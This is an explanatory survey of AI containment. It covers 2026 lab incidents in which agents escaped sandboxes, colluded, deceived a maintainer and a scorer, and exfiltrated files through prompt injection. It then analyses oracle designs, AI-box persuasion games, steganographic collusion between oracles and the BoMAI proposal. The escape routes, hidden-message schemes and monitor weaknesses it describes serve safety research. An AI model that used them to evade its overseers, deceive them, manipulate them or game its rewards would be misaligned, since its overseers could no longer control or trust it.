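The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of incident between 25 and 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gives models open internet access and disables some of their safety filters to learn what they could do if someone misused them. Because the agents already had open internet access, the runs tested how they behaved rather than whether a container could hold them.

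In 122 runs with seven models, the institute found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, spread over 10 runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of the 19 came from Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent directed sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour at a human software maintainer, who rejected the code it offered. The institute found no evidence of harm to anyone.

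AISI's rate of roughly one run in twelve is much higher than Anthropic's, but the two are not comparable. AISI counted unsanctioned actions by agents that already had internet access, on a single type of task, while Anthropic counted breaches across a very large collection of runs. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had also not explicitly told its agents what they were forbidden to do online. A clear instruction might have prevented many of these actions. The result shows what some current models may do when nothing stops them and nobody has spelled out the limits.

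AISI noticed the unusual network traffic itself and began investigating within an hour, according to Cyber Daily. It then stopped the tests. OpenAI had received comparable warnings for weeks, which suggests that an open connection can do less damage when someone monitors it than a closed connection that nobody monitors.

Researchers also have benchmarks in which they ask a model to break out of a sandbox, but these measure how well it can escape, not whether it would try without being asked.

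### How Anthropic contains Claude in its products

Outside the laboratory, companies have to contain agents that customers use for daily work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, describes defences at three points. The environment sets hard limits on what an agent can reach. Training, instructions and automatic filters influence what the model tends to do within those limits. Restrictions on outside tools and documents reduce the chance that text written by a third party will redirect the agent.

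Anthropic uses a different environment for each of three products:

| Product | What the environment restricts | What it leaves to the model's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, when it runs code | The code runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and cannot touch the user's computer | What the code does during the session, and how Claude uses any outside services the user has connected |
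| Claude Code, for programmers | On the user's computer, Claude can write only inside the project folder and has no network access by default | What it reads, what it changes in the project, and what it asks the user to allow |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | Code runs in a virtual machine that sees only folders the user has shared, and passwords stay outside | What it does with the shared files, and what it sends to permitted addresses |

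Anthropic came to rely on hard limits partly because human supervision worked badly. Users of Claude Code approved about 93 per cent of its requests for permission and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Babcock and colleagues foresaw the same problem of ignored alarms for tripwires, but users of Claude Code have to answer each request before the work can continue. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84 per cent.

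Influencing the model's behaviour is not enough either. Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code misses about 17 per cent of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude harmful instructions that looked routine, and Claude sent secret credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from a legitimate user, so the filters had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concludes that only a limit on which files Claude can read or where it can send data would have prevented this.

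Hard limits have failed too. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its designers treated that address as safe. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude send a user's documents to a stranger's account at the same address, even though the sandbox was working as designed. Anthropic now checks which account a message is for as well as its address.

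This is another case of Lampson's legitimate channel carrying something its designers never intended. As OpenAI did with its package service, the designers approved a destination without working out everything an agent could do there.

Strong isolation also makes an agent harder to watch. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

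### Poor configuration or weak walls

Security specialists disagree about what to learn from these failures. Some blame the way laboratories built and ran their environments. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who says he is mostly assessing other people's arguments, points out that OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July without fixing an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks.

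On this view, stricter separation would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's timeline offers some support. On 9 July an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its container tried to reach the internet directly, and the network controls stopped it. It got out only through the package service. If OpenAI had copied the necessary packages onto machines with no network connection, that route would not have existed.

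Others doubt that the usual isolation methods are strong enough, however carefully people configure them. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Schneier (2026) says of virtual machines, "It won't work". He quotes someone who tested a model called GPT 5.6-Cyber against a virtual machine and was struck by how often it escaped. The experimenter concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many parts that an agent can attack.

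That result does not fit well with Anthropic's experience, in which standard isolation software was dependable and the parts Anthropic had built itself failed. The attacker may explain the difference. Anthropic was describing products in ordinary use, while the experimenter had a model with strong security skills that was trying to get out. OpenAI's agents were more like the experimenter's model, and they defeated both the package service and the machines it ran on.

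Schneier's verdict may also be too sweeping. In a comment on his post, a reader quotes another passage, apparently by the same experimenter, about Firecracker, a virtual machine deliberately kept small. The agent froze the computer but did not escape, though the experimenter thought it might have with more time. Other readers argue that virtual machines were never meant as security barriers, and one recommends using a separate physical computer with few or no connections.

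Using separate computers would address the weakness of virtual machines, but the computers could still exchange messages through any service they share, such as a package server. Complete separation would prevent this too, but would make the tests harder to run. OpenAI says it provided the package service and the web cache because some of the work needed them, and it was running tens of thousands of agents at once. The case for stricter separation is strongest for tests like ExploitGym, where the operators have switched off the filters and asked the model to attack something. It is much weaker for everyday products, since an office assistant that cannot connect to anything is of little use.

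### What the cases can show about a superintelligence

None of these agents came close to superintelligence. They misjudged how the scorer worked, disrupted each other's efforts and wrote down much of what they planned. A sandbox that cannot hold systems like these is unlikely to hold a far more capable one.

These cases provide much less evidence about the heavy containment that Yampolskiy proposed. None of the laboratories limited an agent to a few yes-or-no answers on a disconnected machine, so they didn't learn whether that would contain it. All the failures occurred in containers that had to let an agent do useful work with ordinary software.

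Schemes that keep many AIs in separate boxes assume that the AIs will not interact. The behavior of OpenAI's agents weakens this assumption. The agents had separate containers and mostly unrelated tasks, but they began to cooperate within hours of finding a shared place to write. A designer of such a scheme would have to show that the boxes share no service, storage or hardware through which a message could pass.

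The evidence about monitoring is the hardest to extend to stronger systems. OpenAI's monitors depend heavily on a model's written reasoning, and these agents stated their intentions there even when they planned to deceive the scorer. A superintelligence trying to mislead its makers might write nothing revealing, or might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

The lessons from the human failures probably apply best to more capable systems, because those failures did not depend on how clever the agents were. Staff saw forbidden internet access in May and an improvised message board in June, but the tests continued. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last. A more capable system may escape without an obvious sign such as a server crash.

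## An AI that only answers questions

An oracle AI is only allowed to answer questions. Unlike the agents in the 2026 incidents, it has no tools. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the standard study of the idea, *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They asked which methods could control an oracle at least as intelligent as a human.

### The oracle and its controls

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assume little about how the AI works inside. It runs on a physical machine in a bounded space, which gives its operators something definite to guard. Its background knowledge sits in a read-only store, such as a saved copy of an encyclopedia, so it can look things up but cannot contact anybody. The operators can reset it after each question, which wipes its memory of the conversation.

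Even if the oracle remembers nothing between sessions, the people who question it do, so their trust in it can still grow. Because the oracle starts each session from the same state, it can work out how it would have reasoned in other sessions, and it might follow a single plan through all of them.

The first method they assess is physical isolation, which they recommend in every case but do not think is enough. Operators could also run several oracles and compare the answers to expose lies. That fails if the oracles give the same false answer, which similar systems with similar goals might well do. Another approach is to control what the oracle believes by hiding facts from it or placing it in a virtual world, though they warn against relying on the virtual world.

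The remaining methods concern the oracle's goals. Programmers could write in a rule that forbids it to affect anything outside its room or after a certain hour, but nobody had defined such limits precisely enough to program them. Trainers could instead reward good answers, but then they would not know what goal the system had acquired. A more technical idea, utility indifference, adjusts the AI's goals so that its expected utility is the same whether or not some event happens, such as its own shutdown. The AI would then have no reason to try to prevent the event.

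Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found none of these methods satisfactory, but they concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an AI that is free to act. Keeping an oracle accurate and contained is easier than giving a free AI goals that are safe in every situation, and several of the other methods work better on an AI that is already in a box. They thought an oracle could still be dangerous, though, mainly because people will use what it tells them.

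### Why an answer is an action

People question an oracle because they intend to act on its answers. If a doctor asks it for a dose and then gives that dose, the oracle has helped cause whatever happens to the patient. An answer that could not change what anyone does would be harmless, but nobody would have a reason to ask for it. Every output that a person reads therefore lets the oracle affect the outside world through any action it can lead the reader to take.

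*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) considers an oracle whose only goal is to answer correctly. If the correct answer depends on events that happen after people read the oracle's answer, even an oracle with no wish to escape has an incentive to influence those events, for example by making a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Suppose a ministry asks an oracle how much petrol drivers will buy next week, and publishes every forecast. Sales average 100 million litres a week, with a standard deviation (a measure of weekly variation) of 10 million. A forecast of 100 million would change nothing. A forecast of 200 million would cause a panic in which drivers emptied every petrol station in the country. The stations hold exactly 200 million litres, so the forecast would come true.

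The oracle earns 1,000 points minus the square of its error. If it answers 100, its average squared error is 100 (the square of the standard deviation), so its expected score is 900. If it answers 200, the answer causes a panic that makes the forecast exactly right, and it gets all 1,000 points. An oracle that optimized only for accuracy would therefore answer 200 and cause the panic. It would not have lied, and a check of its past forecasts would show an excellent record.

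An oracle that also cared about its score on later questions would have further reasons to manipulate people. It could score higher if they gave it more computing power or asked it easier questions, and the answer that helped its later scores most might be an argument for letting it out.

### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky devised a game in 2002 to test whether such an argument could work. He had often told people that a superhuman AI would talk its way out of a box, and they replied that they could always say no. In the game, one person plays the contained AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who reads the AI's output and decides whether to let it out. They talk by text for at least two hours.

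Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in the box, but both let him out. He later played three more games against people who offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped playing.

Both early games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol after the second game, and says he had kept to the AI's side of it voluntarily in both. Its main provisions are:

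- The person playing the AI may offer or threaten anything within the story, but may not use real bribes or threats.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but can resist by any means, including a flat refusal to be convinced.
- The AI's player decides the result of any test within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one and both players assume that it works.
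- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both consent.

The secrecy rule exists because people who read the winning argument would say that it would not have worked on them. But the rule also prevents outsiders from checking whether a gatekeeper gave in to help publicise the danger of AI, or whether a player broke the rules. Nor can researchers use the transcripts to learn how to train a better gatekeeper.

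Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The five games were not a random sample, since he chose his opponents and at first accepted only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Even in a random sample, three wins out of five would be compatible with a true success rate between about 15 and 95 per cent. He did worse once the stakes rose, which might mean that people resist harder when they have more to lose, but three games at higher stakes are too few to establish this.

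Other people have played since. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage also found Yudkowsky's rules unsatisfactory and wrote a modified set. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game from the gatekeeper's side. These reports don't establish how often the AI player wins, because players choose whether to write about their games and a surprising result makes a better story.

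If the players reported the games honestly, some people who felt certain that no words could make them release an AI were wrong. A candidate's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they would be a reliable gatekeeper.

It is harder to judge how far the result applies to a real box. A real AI might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky, and it could offer real benefits instead of imaginary ones. But a real gatekeeper would be risking much more than $10. A laboratory could also let the gatekeeper leave the conversation, or require several people to agree before the AI is released.

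The game also leaves out the easier route, in which the AI provides the blueprint of a dangerous machine and somebody builds it. A real oracle would then not need to be released. Under the protocol, however, a gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint has not lost, because nobody has voluntarily released the AI.

### How persuasive AI is now

Experiments with language models now have far larger samples than the box games. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments (they published their plans before collecting data). These included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated the statement again.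 A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back after coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

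| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI shifted opinions by about 13 points on average. None of the individual estimates for laypeople and debaters exceeded the AI's. Coaching may have helped the debaters a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

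In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group. The AI increased them by 21.3 pence, so its advantage extended to getting people to give away real money, though at most £1 each.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits, compared with 37 without them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at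 noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

These participants were not guarding anything, had no instructions to resist, and faced no consequences for changing their minds about a policy. If a gatekeeper's willingness to release an AI starts at 5 on a 100-point scale and rises by 13 points, the gatekeeper still refuses. A trained gatekeeper would also know that the system may be trying to manipulate them.

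An average can hide large individual shifts. Of the participants who at first opposed the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. A contained AI needs to persuade someone only once, and it might have months to do it, while the median conversation in the experiment lasted 14 minutes. A superintelligence would also be much better at persuasion than the models tested, which were available by May 2026.

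The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A laboratory could therefore require a long delay, with no further conversation, before any decision to release. The experiment cannot show how long the delay must be, because it measured nothing between the first day and the fifth month.

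Babcock and colleagues suggested restricting the AI's information about the staff, partly so that it could not tailor its arguments to them. The evidence on tailoring is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a 2025 study in which personalisation had only small effects. If the second is closer to the truth, hiding personal details gives less protection than Babcock and colleagues hoped, and limiting how much the AI can write gives more.

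A moderate limit would not be enough, though. The slowed AI wrote messages of about 55 words and was still as persuasive as coached champions.

### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

Armstrong's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) approaches the problem from the other side, by changing what the oracle gains from its answers. An oracle that received the same reward whatever it wrote would have no reason to manipulate anyone. It would also have no reason to write anything useful. Armstrong's first repair, the counterfactual oracle, rewards accuracy only on occasions when nobody reads the answer:

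1. People ask about something they will be able to measure later, such as next week's petrol sales.
2. The oracle writes its answer.
3. A random device that the oracle cannot influence decides whether to hide the answer. This happens rarely, perhaps once in a hundred questions.
4. If the device hides the answer, no human ever reads it. An automated system waits for the outcome, measures how close the answer came, and rewards the oracle accordingly.
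5. If the device does not hide the answer, people read it and use it as they like, and the oracle gets nothing.

The rule is R′ = I × R, where R is the ordinary reward for accuracy and I is 1 if the device hid the answer and 0 if it did not. R should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle earns the highest reward on average by giving its honest expectation. The rule in the petrol example, 1,000 points minus the squared error, is a proper scoring rule.

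If the forecast has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being hidden, the oracle no longer gains by causing a panic. When nobody reads the forecast, there is no panic, and sales average 100. A forecast of 100 therefore earns 900 points when hidden, or 9 points on average over all cases. A forecast of 200 would have an average squared error of 10,100, because it misses the mean by 100 and sales also vary. It would earn minus 9,100 points when hidden, or minus 91 on average. The oracle therefore answers 100, and the ministry gets an honest forecast in the other 99 cases out of 100.

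*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* explains that this works because the oracle can influence the world only when people read its answer, but would gain from doing so only when they don't. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result with a diagram that shows the real world beside one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second world, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

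The random device must act after the oracle has finished writing, and the oracle must not be able to predict the result. If the oracle knew in advance that people would read its answer, every possible answer would be worth zero to it, and it would have no reason to prefer a true one.

### What the counterfactual oracle cannot do

A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Sometimes people want to know this. If it predicts that a flood will kill 500 people, the authorities can evacuate the valley and prevent the deaths. But the design cannot help them if they ask how many will die once they have read the answer and acted on it, because the oracle's reward never depends on what happens after someone reads its answer.

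It is equally unsuited to giving advice. Suppose engineers ask for the best bridge design. When the device hides the answer, nobody builds the bridge, so the automated system has no outcome to measure. It also works poorly for questions that take decades to settle or have no measurable answer.

People could get around some of this by asking the oracle to predict human work, such as what a research team will write in next year's report if it gets no help. If the device hides the answer, the team does the year's work and the automated system compares its report with the prediction. Otherwise, the team gets a year's research at once. This would make the oracle much more useful, but it would bring back long answers, which leave more room for a hidden message if the reward rule fails to produce the motives its designers intended.

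Training such a system could be slow. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that the system's training examples are the occasions when its answer is hidden. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the operators have to ask 10,000 questions to get 100 examples, and wait for the outcome of each. Hiding more answers would speed up training but leave people without help more often. Some questions are also too urgent to risk getting no answer.

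The design does not protect the automated system that gives the reward. An answer that no human reads could still exploit a flaw in the software that scores it. A participant in the discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* asks how anyone could secure that system and its container against a superintelligence. In July 2026, by METR's account, OpenAI's agents broke into another company mainly to learn how their scorer worked, which is an example of the motive for such an exploit.

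The safety argument also assumes that the oracle cares only about the current question. In the petrol example, its average reward is 9 points per question because the device hides one answer in a hundred. If the device hid them all, the average would be 900. An oracle that cared about future questions would gain a lot by using the answers people read to persuade them to hide more. Resetting its memory would not remove this motive if its goals extended beyond the current session.

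This reasoning assumes that the oracle's goal is to get the reward. If training had given it some other goal, R′ would still describe how the operators award points, but we could not use it to predict what the system would do with an answer that people read.

### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong's second repair, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the oracle's output and lets people read all of it. Users write a short list of possible answers before they ask their question. The oracle picks one, the users act on it, and they measure the result after a fixed period. The oracle's reward depends only on that result, and the episode then ends.

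Suppose a company has eight candidate materials for a battery and asks the oracle which will last longest. The oracle picks number 5. Engineers build a battery from it, charge and drain the battery for 30 days, and reward the oracle with one point for each per cent of the original capacity that remains, so a battery that keeps 82 per cent earns it 82 points.

An oracle that picks its answer from a list can give advice, unlike a counterfactual oracle, because its reward depends on what happens when people follow that advice. It therefore still has an incentive to influence the world, and its safety depends on every item on the list being safe to carry out. If the list contains only batteries that are safe to build, for example, a hostile oracle can do no worse than choose the worst battery. Yampolskiy's safe questions rely on the same principle.

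Choosing one item from a list of n releases log₂ n bits of information, so picking one of eight materials releases three. One yes-or-no answer releases one bit, and k of them release k bits, enough to single out one of 2ᵏ possibilities. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so one of the 294-word messages in the persuasion experiment carries about 1,800 bits, as much as 1,800 yes-or-no answers from an oracle.

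These figures hold only if the oracle's choice of answer is the only information that gets out. If an oracle choosing between two answers can also stay silent, it has three options, and each response can carry almost 1.6 bits instead of one. If it could also reply at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, the timing would add about ten bits. The operators should therefore release every answer at a fixed time and count silence as one of the listed options.

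The list also limits what people can ask. They cannot request a new proof, explanation or design that nobody has thought of, because they would have to write it down first. They could get round this by asking whether the first bit of the ideal computer program is 1, then the second, and so on. A program of 10,000 bytes has 80,000 bits, so at 100 questions a day they would have all of it in a little over two years. The list would not protect them from this program, because nobody would have checked it in advance.

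Few operators would do anything so obviously unwise, but ordinary repeated use can have a similar effect. Imagine that engineers designing a chemical plant consult the oracle on 30 decisions, each between two options that they have checked. By following its answers, they choose one of about a billion possible plants. They have checked the 60 options individually but not the combinations, some of which may be dangerous even though each part seems safe. To stay protected, they would have to examine the finished design as carefully as if the oracle had invented it.

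Resetting the oracle after each question makes it harder for the system to pursue a plan across many questions, since it does not remember its earlier answers. But the thirtieth question about a chemical plant will usually describe the 29 decisions before it, and the oracle can use that description in place of a memory.

### When there is more than one oracle

Both repairs assume that there is only one oracle. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong himself describes how several oracles could defeat these repairs through acausal trade. This is cooperation without communication, which is possible because each agent can predict what the other will do.

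If 8,000 low-bandwidth oracles each released ten bits, together they could transmit the 80,000-bit program from the earlier example in a single round. That program might be a hostile AI, which would take over and give every oracle the highest possible reward. The oracles would need to agree on which part each would supply, and identical systems might manage this by reasoning in the same way.

Just two counterfactual oracles could help each other earn rewards. Each would hide the design of a hostile AI in the least significant digits of its answer, where it would barely reduce accuracy. The AI designed by each oracle would reward the other oracle. Hiding one oracle's answer does not prevent this, because people may still be reading the other's. An oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is hidden. If a separate device for each oracle hides one answer in a hundred, and the two devices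 work independently, then somebody is reading the second oracle's answer in 99 per cent of the cases where the first's is hidden.

Armstrong claims only that oracles might do this, depending on how they make decisions, what they want and what other precautions are in place. An oracle that considers only the direct effects of its own answer gains nothing by helping another, so the scenario requires oracles that treat their own choice as evidence of what similar systems will choose.

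A milder version of the problem can arise without such reasoning. Suppose two forecasters each learn from occasions when their own forecast is hidden, and each predicts a quantity that the other's published forecasts affect. Each then learns from a world that the other has influenced, so the two could gradually drift towards manipulative predictions that neither would have learned alone.

If one operator owns all the oracles, a shared random device can hide all their answers at once. Each oracle would then earn its reward only when nobody was reading any of the answers. This seems to deal with the milder version, but it leaves the operator without any help whenever the answers are hidden.

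Another proposal, from a commenter on Armstrong's post, is for each oracle to forecast a world in which its algorithm produces a blank wherever it runs, including inside any other oracle that works the same way. No copy could then rely on another copy's answer. However, it is hard to define what counts as the same algorithm. The commenter compares the problem to editing a simulated world so that every attempt to calculate the millionth digit of pi gives a 7, which is easy to imagine but hard to specify. The commenter also suspects that two oracles of different types would still be dangerous together.

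Neither proposal covers an oracle that belongs to somebody else. If the random device withholds a ministry's petrol forecast, the ministry may ask another company's oracle, and its own oracle could foresee this. To keep its own oracle's incentives intact, the ministry would have to go without any AI forecast that week, and so would everyone else whose forecast could change how much petrol people buy.

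## A learner confined to a room with its operator

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle gains nothing by influencing people, because it earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) removes the incentive in another way. In its design, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a person reads everything the agent writes, but the agent can earn no more reward once that person is free to act on it in the outside world.

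BoMAI is a reinforcement learner that people would reward for doing a task well. However, a sufficiently capable learner could get more reward by seizing control of the source of the reward and neutralising anyone who might interfere. Cohen and colleagues regard this as the correct behaviour for a system that maximises reward, and they expect it of AIXI, Hutter's earlier idealised learner. They want an "unambitious" agent, meaning one that would not earn more reward by gaining power outside its room.

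### The room and the door

A human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room with one door. At each step BoMAI displays a message of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps and a time limit. An operator who wants to leave early presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens and gives BoMAI a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

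BoMAI chooses its messages to maximise only the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the rewards for that episode are fixed. Suppose an episode has ten steps and the operator has given 0.7 for each of the first six, a total of 4.2. If BoMAI now persuades the operator to leave and put it in charge of a company, it receives no reward for the last four steps and finishes with 4.2, whereas it would finish with 7 if it kept answering questions at the same standard.

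Cohen and colleagues include an operator to score work that no program can score, such as a research proposal, rather than to guard BoMAI. For simpler tasks, they would let an automatic system give the reward. Unlike a gatekeeper, the operator does not have to resist persuasion for the argument about incentives to hold, because even an operator who would do anything for BoMAI cannot raise its reward by leaving the room.

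The door rule gives BoMAI an incentive to keep the operator in the room, as the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out in the discussion under Cohen's post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). Suppose an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, BoMAI gets more reward by answering no, because the rewards end when the operator leaves for hospital. Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks that an operator can judge without leaving. He also agreed that the operator could give a single reward that ends the episode, which would remove the incentive.

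### How BoMAI learns and plans

BoMAI starts with a vast set of world-models. A world-model is a program that takes the history so far and BoMAI's next message, and gives the probability of each possible reply and reward. Every model has a prior weight, which is its probability before any evidence. BoMAI updates these weights by Bayes' rule:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) × P(h | ν) / Σ w(ν′) × P(h | ν′)

Here ν is a world-model, w(ν) is its prior weight, and h is the history of messages, replies and rewards. P(h | ν) is the probability ν assigned to the replies and rewards that occurred. The sum runs over every model ν′ in the set and makes the new weights add up to 1.

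At the start of an episode BoMAI takes the model with the highest weight and plans as if it were true. It looks for the policy π (a rule for choosing each message, given the history) with the largest value of

V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ]

where r₁ to rₘ are the rewards for the m steps of this episode, and E is the average that the chosen model predicts if BoMAI follows π. The agent is "myopic" because the sum stops at m.

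A learner that always follows its best current model may never discover that the model is wrong about actions it has not tried. BoMAI therefore hands some episodes to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who chooses all its messages. The probability that the mentor takes over is

p = min(1, η × IG)

where η is a positive constant that sets how readily BoMAI asks for help. IG is the information gain BoMAI expects from a mentor-led episode. To calculate it, BoMAI takes each combination of a world-model and a policy the mentor might be following, and compares its weight before the episode with its weight afterwards. IG is the average, over the ways the episode might go, of Σ w_after × log(w_after / w_before).

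If two combinations remain, equally likely, and one mentor-led episode would show which is right, the expected gain is one bit. With η = 0.1, the mentor takes over with probability 0.1. Once BoMAI is 99 per cent sure of one combination, the expected gain falls to about 0.08 bits and the probability to about 0.008.

Cohen uses a human for exploration because the automatic methods he had considered were unsafe. He writes that an agent driven purely by curiosity would have to try killing everyone to check that this was not "a weird cheat code".

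### Two models that agree about the past

Because of the door, outside events cannot raise BoMAI's reward, but BoMAI acts on its model's predictions, and the model could be wrong about this. Cohen and colleagues give the example of two world-models. One treats the reward as the number the operator types, and the other treats it as the number stored in the computer, which somebody could alter after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models have predicted every past reward equally well.

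Suppose BoMAI can either answer a question well or spend the episode persuading the operator to have the memory changed to 1 afterwards. The operator would type a reward of 0.8 for the good answer and only 0.5 for the persuasion, but the tampering would succeed 90% of the time.

| Plan | Value if the typed number counts | Value if the stored number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question well | 0.8 | 0.8 |
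| Have the memory altered | 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 |

BoMAI answers the question if it uses the typed-number model, but if it uses the stored-number model, it tries to get the memory altered, which gives it a reason to influence the outside world. More data of the same kind would not help, because Bayes' rule multiplies both models' weights by the same amount after every episode, so the model with the larger prior weight continues to have the larger weight.

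Cohen and colleagues therefore build the prior to favour models in which the outside world stands still during an episode. Each world-model runs on a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. This one has two tapes for its working. The first is unlimited, but the machine can use it only between episodes. The second has ℓ cells and is the only working tape available during an episode, when the machine must produce its predictions of replies and rewards. The prior weight of a model shrinks as ℓ grows:

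w(ν) ∝ β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1 and ∝ means "is proportional to".

The typed-number model can put off computing events in the outside world until the episode is over, when it has unlimited space. The stored-number model must compute what the operator will do after leaving before it can produce the reward, so it must fit those events onto the short tape. Suppose the stored-number model needs 110 cells and the typed-number model needs 100. With β = 1/2, the ten extra cells cut the stored-number model's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

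That may not be enough, because the prior also depends on the program itself. If the program's contribution favoured the stored-number model by 5,000 to 1, that model would still lead by about 5 to 1. With β = 1/10, the penalty is a factor of ten billion, and the typed-number model would lead by two million to 1. A small enough β always puts the typed-number model ahead, but the operators cannot tell from BoMAI's predictions whether theirs is small enough.

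A small β also delays useful learning. If β were 1/10, a more accurate model of the operator that needed ten extra cells would start with one ten-billionth of its rival's weight. If it assigned each actual reply twice the probability that its rival did, it would need about 33 replies to catch up, compared with ten when β is 1/2.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, extended the penalty to the Turing machine's internal states, which are also a kind of memory. Doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell of tape, so the revised prior penalises ℓ + log₂ S, where S is the number of states.

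### What the theorems establish

The results about BoMAI's ability rest on an assumption called prior support. The true environment, written μ, must be among BoMAI's world-models, and the mentor's actual policy, πʰ, must be among the policies it considers. BoMAI's initial uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its prior, must also be finite. Three results follow:

- BoMAI consults the mentor less and less. If pᵢ is the probability that the mentor leads episode i, the expected value of Σ pᵢ² is at most η × Ent(w) / (w(μ) × w(πʰ)), where Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior. Each episode yields an expected information gain of at least pᵢ × IG, which is at least pᵢ² / η. BoMAI has only a finite amount to learn, so these gains cannot add up to infinity.
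- BoMAI's predictions become accurate, both for its own policy and for the mentor's. If its predictions about the mentor's policy stayed wrong, it would expect to learn something by asking, and the probability of asking would not fall to zero.
- BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. By then it correctly predicts what its own plan and the mentor's would earn, and it picks the plan with the highest prediction.

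A probability of 1/i would satisfy the first result. The mentor would then lead about 14 of the first million episodes.

Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than its mentor, because no person comes close to learning everything they could from their observations. They call this speculation, and the theorem guarantees only that BoMAI will do no worse than the mentor.

A world-model is "benign" if the reward it predicts corresponds to something real that does not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the same episode. The typed number meets this condition, unlike the stored number. The safety theorem also assumes that any non-benign model that is accurate enough about what happens under BoMAI's actual policy needs more memory during an episode than μ does. The theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches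 1.

The proof relies on BoMAI's chosen model eventually becoming as accurate as anyone requires. By the memory assumption, a model that accurate must use more memory than μ if it is not benign. With a small enough β, BoMAI will probably eventually stop choosing models that use more memory than μ, and will therefore stop choosing models that are not benign.

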